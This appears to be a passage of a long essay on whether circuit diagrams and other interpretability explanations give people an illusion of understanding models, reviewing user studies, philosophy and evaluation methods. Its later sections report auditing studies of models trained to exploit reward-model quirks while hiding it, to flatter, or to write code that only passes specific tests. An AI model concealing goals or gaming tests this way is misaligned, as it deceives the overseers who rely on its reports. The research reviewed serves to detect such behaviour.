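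Someone can read a chart correctly without suspecting that the data behind it are wrong, so those figures don't show that the participants had misunderstood the charts. A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience tested understanding more directly by asking what the axes meant. One axis in each type of chart showed the score the tool had calculated. The table shows how well participants described that axis.

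| What the chart explained | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| The effect of one input | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
| The model overall | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

Participants who got the axis wrong often thought the score was the model's prediction. Those who just repeated the axis title may have done so as much from haste as from ignorance, since they had to type their answers in a survey that took about 44 minutes. But even if everyone who repeated the title understood the axis, about half of the participants didn't.

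About half of the survey participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the charts' content did affect them, but they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not.

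Some of the trust came from the tools' reputation. One of the 11 data scientists admitted to not fully grasping what SHAP values were, but reasoned that the tool was popular and must be showing them for a reason. Sloman and Rabb's participants had similarly felt they understood a phenomenon better when they heard that scientists understood it.

Participants who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those who had used it for longer were also less willing to deploy the model and less confident that the explanations (*r* = −0.17) and the model (*r* = −0.27) were reasonable. These correlations account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong. The analyses were also exploratory, and there were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience was worried by the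 jump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts.

### Later experiments with practitioners

The 2020 study had no comparison group without the tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added one in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners, who answered questions about a model that predicts which Titanic passengers survived. Practitioners given static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without interpretability tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

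The researchers think people settled for answers that seemed good enough. In their example, the model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and someone asks which change to her details would reverse the prediction. Lowering her fare would reverse it. Making her 70 also sounds right, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but she was travelling first class, which offsets the effect of age.

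The researchers had expected interactive tools to encourage more careful thought, but the tools demanded more effort without eliminating the illusion of understanding. In exploratory analyses, previous experience with machine learning or interpretability tools didn't protect people from it. People who answered accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident.

That last result seems to conflict with the 2020 survey, in which people who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (*r* = 0.49). This may be because the survey tested how accurately people read information from the charts, whereas the later experiment tested them on the data and the model. People who are rightly confident that they can read a chart may then feel equally confident about the model without good reason. Expert readers of circuit diagrams could make the same mistake.

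The experiment's findings may apply more to experts who read the diagrams than to the researchers who draw them. Practitioners without the tools had to explore the data themselves and learned more from doing so. The researchers who drew the Dallas diagram had likewise spent a long time with the full graph and run the interventions, while a colleague at another laboratory may see only the diagram.

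Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 experts and 11 novices who used SHAP on the Titanic data. The experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively, while the novices tended to let the charts guide their exploration. Despite this apparent caution, the experts answered 74.2% of ten questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for the novices. Both groups were very confident, the experts at 6.1 out of 7 and the novices at 5.95.

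With so few participants, chance could easily explain the gap in accuracy, so the study doesn't show that expertise makes people worse. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices were more accurate because they studied every chart while the experts skimmed. The experts were also fairly junior. The researchers classified people as experts or novices mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge, and the participants' average age was 25.

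Kaur worked on all three of these studies, which used tables of data about people and charts of how inputs relate to predictions. None of them involved the features or connections inside a neural network, but they show that working with machine learning professionally isn't enough to make someone read a chart about a model reliably.

### The dispute over the sense of understanding

Experts, like everyone else, often rely on a feeling that something has become clear. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that overconfidence distorts this feeling so much that it is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, and concluded that philosophers of science should do without the notion of understanding. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, objects that Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations, and notes that other researchers have criticised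 the evidence for a general bias towards overconfidence.

Rozenblit and Keil's experiments avoid both problems, and Ylikoski draws a less drastic conclusion from them. He thinks understanding is an ability, and the feeling of understanding is a fallible sign of it. People who understand something can control it, predict what it will do or explain what would have happened if things had been different. The more situations they can do this for, the better they understand it. This is essentially tested understanding, and Trout's criticism doesn't apply to it because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

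Another philosopher, Henk de Regt, defends understanding by arguing that scientists can use a theory to explain things only if it is intelligible to them, meaning roughly that they can see how to work with it. A physicist who can tell what a theory implies before doing the exact calculation can build models with it, while someone who has the correct equations but no sense of what follows from them will struggle. De Regt and Trout could both be right, because de Regt is describing a skill and Trout a feeling.

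Circuit diagrams are plausibly intelligible in de Regt's sense. It is much easier to think of replacing Texas with California when looking at a box labelled "Texas" than at hundreds of unlabelled nodes. When the researchers tried that replacement, they learned something about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

But Ylikoski also warns that scientists can mistake understanding a theory for understanding the thing it describes. Learning to use a complicated theory is hard work, and scientists often have no other way to think about the subject. Circuit research seems especially open to this confusion, because researchers compute attribution graphs from a replacement model. Someone could know that model thoroughly and still be wrong about the original. The error correction makes the mistake harder to notice by ensuring that the two models give the same output on the prompt.

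Keil has suggested that the feeling of understanding also signals that we know enough to stop looking, which is useful because nobody has time to investigate everything. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that this makes people vulnerable to systems of thought that make it easy to sort things into categories and connect them. Such systems produce a feeling of clarity, and people may stop inquiring before they find the flaws. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical targets that bureaucracies use.

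Nguyen is mostly concerned with systems that exploit this feeling, and there is no reason to think that circuit researchers intend to exploit it. But an honestly simplified diagram could still have the same effect. The practitioners who spent a fifth as much time on the Titanic questions when they had charts may be an example, although the charts also gave them less reason to do their own analysis. Clarity doesn't always end inquiry. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear two-step account of the Dallas prompt and still reported the shortcut.

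### Pressures on scientists

Ylikoski argues that scientists are in a harder position than the students in Keil's experiments, who could compare their explanations with an expert's. Scientists working on an open question have no correct answer to check against. Journals give authors detailed instructions for reporting data and methods but don't tell them how to present an explanation, which often appears only vaguely in the discussion at the end. Because research is divided among specialists, scientists also have to judge work they aren't competent to assess, so they rely on signs such as reputation.

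Ylikoski acknowledges that these are hypotheses. He found little empirical research on the subject and doesn't estimate how much any of the factors matters. But they fit circuit research quite well. Nobody has a correct account of Haiku's workings to check a graph against, and the person who interprets a graph may not be the person who trained the replacement model.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* is also an argument rather than an experiment. It lists nine overlapping illusions, including the belief that a model that predicts well must also explain. Its best example is from the 1690s, when Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely. The explanation he gave would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

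The account of the indirect-object circuit had a similar weakness. Its recipe gives the right name on the original sentences but no answer when the text mentions Mary twice. Good predictions are still valuable evidence, especially when they are about new cases, but success on familiar cases doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

Another illusion on the list is the belief that the best experts completely understand something one doesn't understand oneself. This is the second kind of overestimation in the argument's conclusion, and specialists may be as prone to it as anyone. A researcher who knows exactly what her own transcoder fails to reproduce may assume that attention researchers have solved their part of the problem, while they assume that she has solved hers.

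In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett describe how a scientific community can come to share an illusion. If many scientists adopt the same AI tools, they may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that suit the tools. Attribution graphs could create a similar illusion. If other researchers follow Ameisen and colleagues in choosing case studies where the frozen attention patterns matter less, the published examples will make the method seem to explain more of what models do than it does.

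Communities can also catch mistakes that individuals miss, as the corrections to earlier circuits show. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that aircraft manufacturers test their designs in wind tunnels rather than relying on equations alone. Circuit researchers can similarly test a diagram by intervening on the original network, and this test doesn't depend on anyone accurately judging their own understanding.

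### Measuring researchers' own calibration

The evidence supports a modest version of premise 6. Expertise can make people better at reading explanations and more cautious about them, but it doesn't reliably stop them from overestimating what they know. How far this applies to interpretability researchers depends on how closely their sense of understanding matches their performance when tested. None of the experiments above measured both in people who make circuit diagrams.

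The mislabelled addition features and the scores for an expert's descriptions of the Dallas boxes show that experts' labels can be wrong or incomplete, but they don't show that the experts were overconfident.

The expert's descriptions of what the Dallas boxes do to the output scored about 0.65. An expert who had expected 0.95 would be poorly calibrated. Asking experts to estimate their score before the test would add very little work to a study like *ADAG*. Researchers who didn't make the diagram should give estimates too, because they may know the methods equally well without having seen what the diagram leaves out.

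## The case for the diagrams and ways to test understanding

Asking experts to estimate their own scores would show how well they judge their understanding, but it wouldn't show that diagrams are a bad way to explain a model. Defenders of circuit diagrams can reply that critics expect too much of the diagrams. Every scientific diagram leaves things out on purpose. A diagram of Claude 3.5 Haiku that left nothing out would be the model itself with every number written out, and nobody could read it. On this view, we should ask whether a diagram leaves out the right things and whether other people can check it.

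### Why leaving things out can help

Simplified diagrams can teach better than realistic ones. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, describe an earlier study by Butcher in which simplified diagrams of the heart helped people connect what they read about blood flow better than realistic ones did. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) draws a similar lesson from research on education, but recommends giving up completeness rather than fidelity, so an explanation can leave out part of a mechanism as long as it is right about the rest.

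The Dallas diagram is incomplete because it omits the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The "Michael Jordan" box arguably loses some fidelity too, because some of its features are not about Jordan.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends some losses of fidelity too. She calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and considers them essential to science. For example, a physicist who ignores air resistance describes a pendulum that doesn't exist, but understands real pendulums better as a result. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) applies Elgin's idea to AI models, arguing that people can understand an opaque model without a strictly true explanation of it. The paper acknowledges that this is controversial for understanding why something happened, which is what the Dallas diagram is meant to explain.

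Physicists also know roughly how much air resistance matters and how to add it back to the calculation. Circuit researchers can measure how much influence error nodes have, but they don't know what those nodes do. The comparison with idealisation therefore works best for omissions whose effects researchers have measured.

### Whether a large model has a short explanation

Some interpretability researchers think a good explanation has to be short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that we understand a set of observations when we can compress them into something that reproduces them or predicts new ones. A pendulum's positions over an hour would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position can regenerate it. Networks that handle new inputs well have learned such regularities, so they should contain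 something that a short explanation can capture.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and describe it as a conjecture.

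In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by tracing molecules. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. They also argue that compression discards unusual cases, where safety risks often arise. Among other examples, they cite a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

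The argument about size is weaker against a circuit diagram than against a short explanation of a whole model, because a diagram covers only one behaviour or one prompt. Most of those terabytes may have nothing to do with Texas. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, since three extra words broke the simple recipe for the "Mary" and "John" sentences.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, like those behind the chart in *Neural Transparency*. This approach also involves simplifying, so researchers would still need to test what people have understood.

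### Diagrams as claims that others can test

A circuit diagram can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because it commits researchers to predictions. Hanna and Ameisen's study of whether language models plan their rhymes is a good example. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they built it around two conditions that could have failed. Features for the rhyming word had to predict the word before the model wrote it, and they had to affect which word it wrote.

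Readers can check some of these claims themselves. The website Neuronpedia displays interactive attribution graphs for selected models, and researchers have published code for making new ones. But *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) points out that letting people explore an explanation doesn't guarantee that they learn what they need. Still, readers benefit if even one critic looks closely. Other researchers found the gaps in the "Mary" and "John" circuit because they had the same model and a precise claim to test.

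Circuit research can also reveal ways to change a model's behaviour. *ADAG* studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. The researchers sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups, and language models labelled each group. They then switched groups off or doubled their activity, and collected 50 answers each time. Without changes, 28% of the answers were harmful. The table shows how this percentage changed for five of the groups.

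| Label | Harmful answers when switched off | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The researchers found parts of the model that strongly affect whether it gives dangerous advice, which is good evidence that this kind of work is useful. But a reader who felt that the five labels made sense would have got at least two of the five effects backwards. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, but the harmful answers disappeared when the researchers switched it off. Switching off "Unsafe pill advice framing", which sounds like a cause of harmful answers, doubled them. The labels are short summaries of longer descriptions, which might have helped the reader.

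### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can turn that exercise into a formal test. They ask people, or other AI models, to predict what a model will do on new inputs, with and without an explanation. If the explanation conveys something true about how the model works, predictions should improve.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on the written explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other AI models then predicted its answer for a similar patient. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

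gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, so the explanations did contain information. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would avoid active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

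Results are less encouraging for harder tasks. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that models' explanations helped users predict the models' news summaries, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Ordinary explanations from two models didn't help other AI models predict what the two would do. After being trained to explain themselves better, the two models gave specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse at predicting.

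All these studies tested written explanations. A test of circuit diagrams could show one group the Dallas diagram, give another the same account in words, and compare their predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) already uses a similar design for written explanations, and has both human users and AI judges make predictions.

Even if readers passed, the diagram might still be wrong about the mechanism. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. The training examples fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring proper nesting. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. The networks never saw such strings in training, and all of them reached at least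 99% accuracy on the kinds of strings they had seen.

In some networks, the attention patterns on familiar strings tracked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so their internal activity helped to predict their behaviour. But when Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns, many of the networks followed the rule better than before. One common type of pattern predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the pattern made the network worse at following it.

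A diagram that showed this pattern causing the behaviour would therefore pass a prediction test even though its main arrow was wrong. That may not matter much to people who only need to know when a model will fail, but anyone who wants to change the model also needs evidence from interventions.

### Finding a flaw that someone has planted

Researchers can also hide a problem in a model and see whether others find it, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues taught a model 52 supposed quirks in this scoring, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to exploit them while hiding that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the problem, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues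 report in *AuditBench* (2026). The teams could use various tools, so this result alone doesn't show how much interpretability helped.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B. They found a feature that became active when the model exploited its scoring quirks, whether adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. But they already knew what to look for, and they weren't sure finding it would have helped an auditing team. The feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text.

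*AuditBench* made the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another AI write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier targets, but lowered it slightly on models trained more strongly to conceal their behaviour. Lists of active features from sparse autoencoders made little difference for any type of model.

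Features did help in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with the features, but in only one of 16 with chat alone. Another model secretly wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. The features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't understand this evidence. It asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

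We can't infer from these results how well people would do with circuit diagrams. *AuditBench* didn't include attribution graphs, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally. But auditing games have a great advantage over studies of ordinary models, because someone knows the correct answer.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

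In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to prove that a network is accurate. With a good explanation, the proof should need less calculation or guarantee higher accuracy.

For example, a hypothetical network might receive two digits from 0 to 9 and have to output the larger. Its output is correct when the right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

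1. Without any understanding, we can run the network on all 100 pairs. This gives its exact accuracy, say 100%.
2. Now suppose that researchers find two parts in the network. One gives the right answer a lead equal to the larger digit plus 1. The other depends only on the smaller digit and reduces the lead by at most 2.5. We can confirm this with 20 measurements, ten for each part.
3. If the larger digit is 2, the lead is at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the answer is right. The same holds for every larger digit. Only the four pairs made of 0s and 1s remain uncertain, and the proof has to count them as wrong. It therefore guarantees at least 96% accuracy.
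4. Suppose instead that the researchers' account is rougher and could overstate the lead by up to 3 points. The proof has to assume the worst, so it works only when the larger digit is at least 5. That leaves 25 uncertain pairs and a guarantee of 75%.

The network is the same, and only the quality of the explanation has changed. Gross and colleagues did this with 151 small networks that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one smaller, then copy what they attend to. There are nearly 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison. The table shows average results for four of the 102 proof strategies.

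| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Use the network's separate parts | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Use much more of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without one technique based on the explanation | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The guarantee should be judged alongside the amount of calculation, because checking every input gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where the proofs need about the same amount of work, but making better use of how the network behaves doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks that fitted the simple explanation more closely.

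*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. Wilson Wu and colleagues have already used this method to distinguish between rival explanations of networks trained on group operations.

However, nobody could yet prove anything like this about the Dallas diagram. Gross and colleagues' networks had one layer, no MLP and a task with a clear right answer. Even there, small unexplained errors were a serious problem, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of errors, even though they mostly cancel out in practice. In one attempt, this made the estimated error so much larger than the real one that the guarantee was worthless. Large models have many more layers in which errors could build up.

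### What readers can do

Readers can also test themselves before deciding how well they understand something. Wiley and colleagues asked students to read six textbook extracts on topics such as cave formation and El Niño, with illustrations for all, some or none of them. Half of the students also sketched each process as they read. The researchers told them that boxes and arrows were enough. Students then put away the text and any sketch, predicted their score on a five-question quiz and later took it.

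Among the 188 students in the analysis, those who sketched got about 40% of the questions right, compared with 36% for the others. They were also better at telling which topics they had understood best. But sketching didn't make them significantly less overconfident. Their predictions were about 12 percentage points too high, compared with 14 for students who didn't sketch. So sketching may help a reader decide which part of a paper to reread, but it doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence.

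Only 30% of the sketches included important causes or relationships, and students scored higher on topics where their sketches included them. This suggests that a reader should try to show why each box affects the next, not just copy the layout. Drawing a diagram may also work better than receiving a finished one. In an earlier study that Wiley and colleagues describe, middle-school students who made their own concept maps judged their understanding more accurately than students who received ready-made ones.

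The illustrations didn't raise students' ratings of their understanding, which is further evidence against a simple version of premise 3. But when students didn't sketch, they were worst at telling which topics they understood when only some of the texts had illustrations. Most interpretability papers likewise have diagrams for only some of their findings.

Explaining a text to oneself before judging how well one understands it has similar benefits, according to research reviewed by Wiley and colleagues, although the gains were small in a recent study with related psychology texts. A reader of the Dallas case study could cover the diagram and try to explain how the model gets from Texas to Austin. She would probably notice that she can't explain how the "Texas" features affect the "say Austin" features.

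Xuan, Sokol and colleagues suggest pairing explanations so that one addresses likely misreadings of the other. An explanation of someone's heart-attack risk might show that cholesterol is the largest factor, and a reader might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A second explanation could show that the smallest change that would alter the result is to lower blood pressure and exercise more. The researchers prefer this to listing everything the first explanation leaves out, which would overwhelm people. The researchers hadn't yet tested the pairs on users.

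For the Dallas prompt, the second explanation could be a small diagram of the paths that bypass Texas. A reader who saw both would be less likely to conclude that the model has only one route to the answer.

Papers could also slow readers down, for instance by asking them to predict the result of an intervention before they read on. This is only a proposal for circuit diagrams, and Kaur and colleagues' Titanic experiment suggests that extra effort alone may not be enough. A specific question, like the one Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked about physical workings, is more promising than a general request to think carefully.

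### What the people who draw the figures can do

The people who draw circuit diagrams could print the unexplained share in the figure. Some of the numbers already exist. Mazur and colleagues checked 86 attribution graphs of their image generator, recording each graph's size after every step and how well its connections matched the original model. After pruning, the median graph still had 310 nodes for features in the image part of the network and 493 for features in the text part. A drawing with eight boxes could include the size of the graph it came from, such as 310 nodes, and the share of influence that came from error nodes.

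A single percentage could easily mislead, since pruning removes a far larger share of the arrows than of the influence. Researchers would need to specify in the note what the percentage measures. Ideally, the percentage would describe the final drawing, which Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure. Readers can use such numbers if they can find them easily, as they could in the *ReTrace* diagrams. But Kaur and colleagues' survey showed how easily people misread even a labelled axis, so researchers would have to test the note's wording.

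Drawing the error nodes would show where the gaps are. They could appear as grey boxes marked "unexplained", with thicker arrows for greater influence. A diagram of Haiku's response to the scrambled malware request would then be mostly grey. In the Dallas diagram, the boxes could show whether the unexplained influence enters near "Texas" or near the answer. However, readers might mistake the grey boxes for real parts of the model.

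A figure could also place a diagram from a randomised network beside the real one. Probes and feature labels have looked convincing on networks that had learned nothing, and readers could see whether the same was true of a diagram. The comparison would be harder for the Dallas prompt, because a fully random network wouldn't answer "Austin", so the two diagrams wouldn't explain the same answer. Researchers could randomise only some of the layers, or have people rate the labels in each diagram without knowing which network they came from and compare the ratings.

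None of the studies described here tested any of these three changes on readers. Researchers could test each one fairly cheaply by showing people the same circuit diagram with and without the change, then comparing how well people think they understand the model with how well they predict its behaviour.
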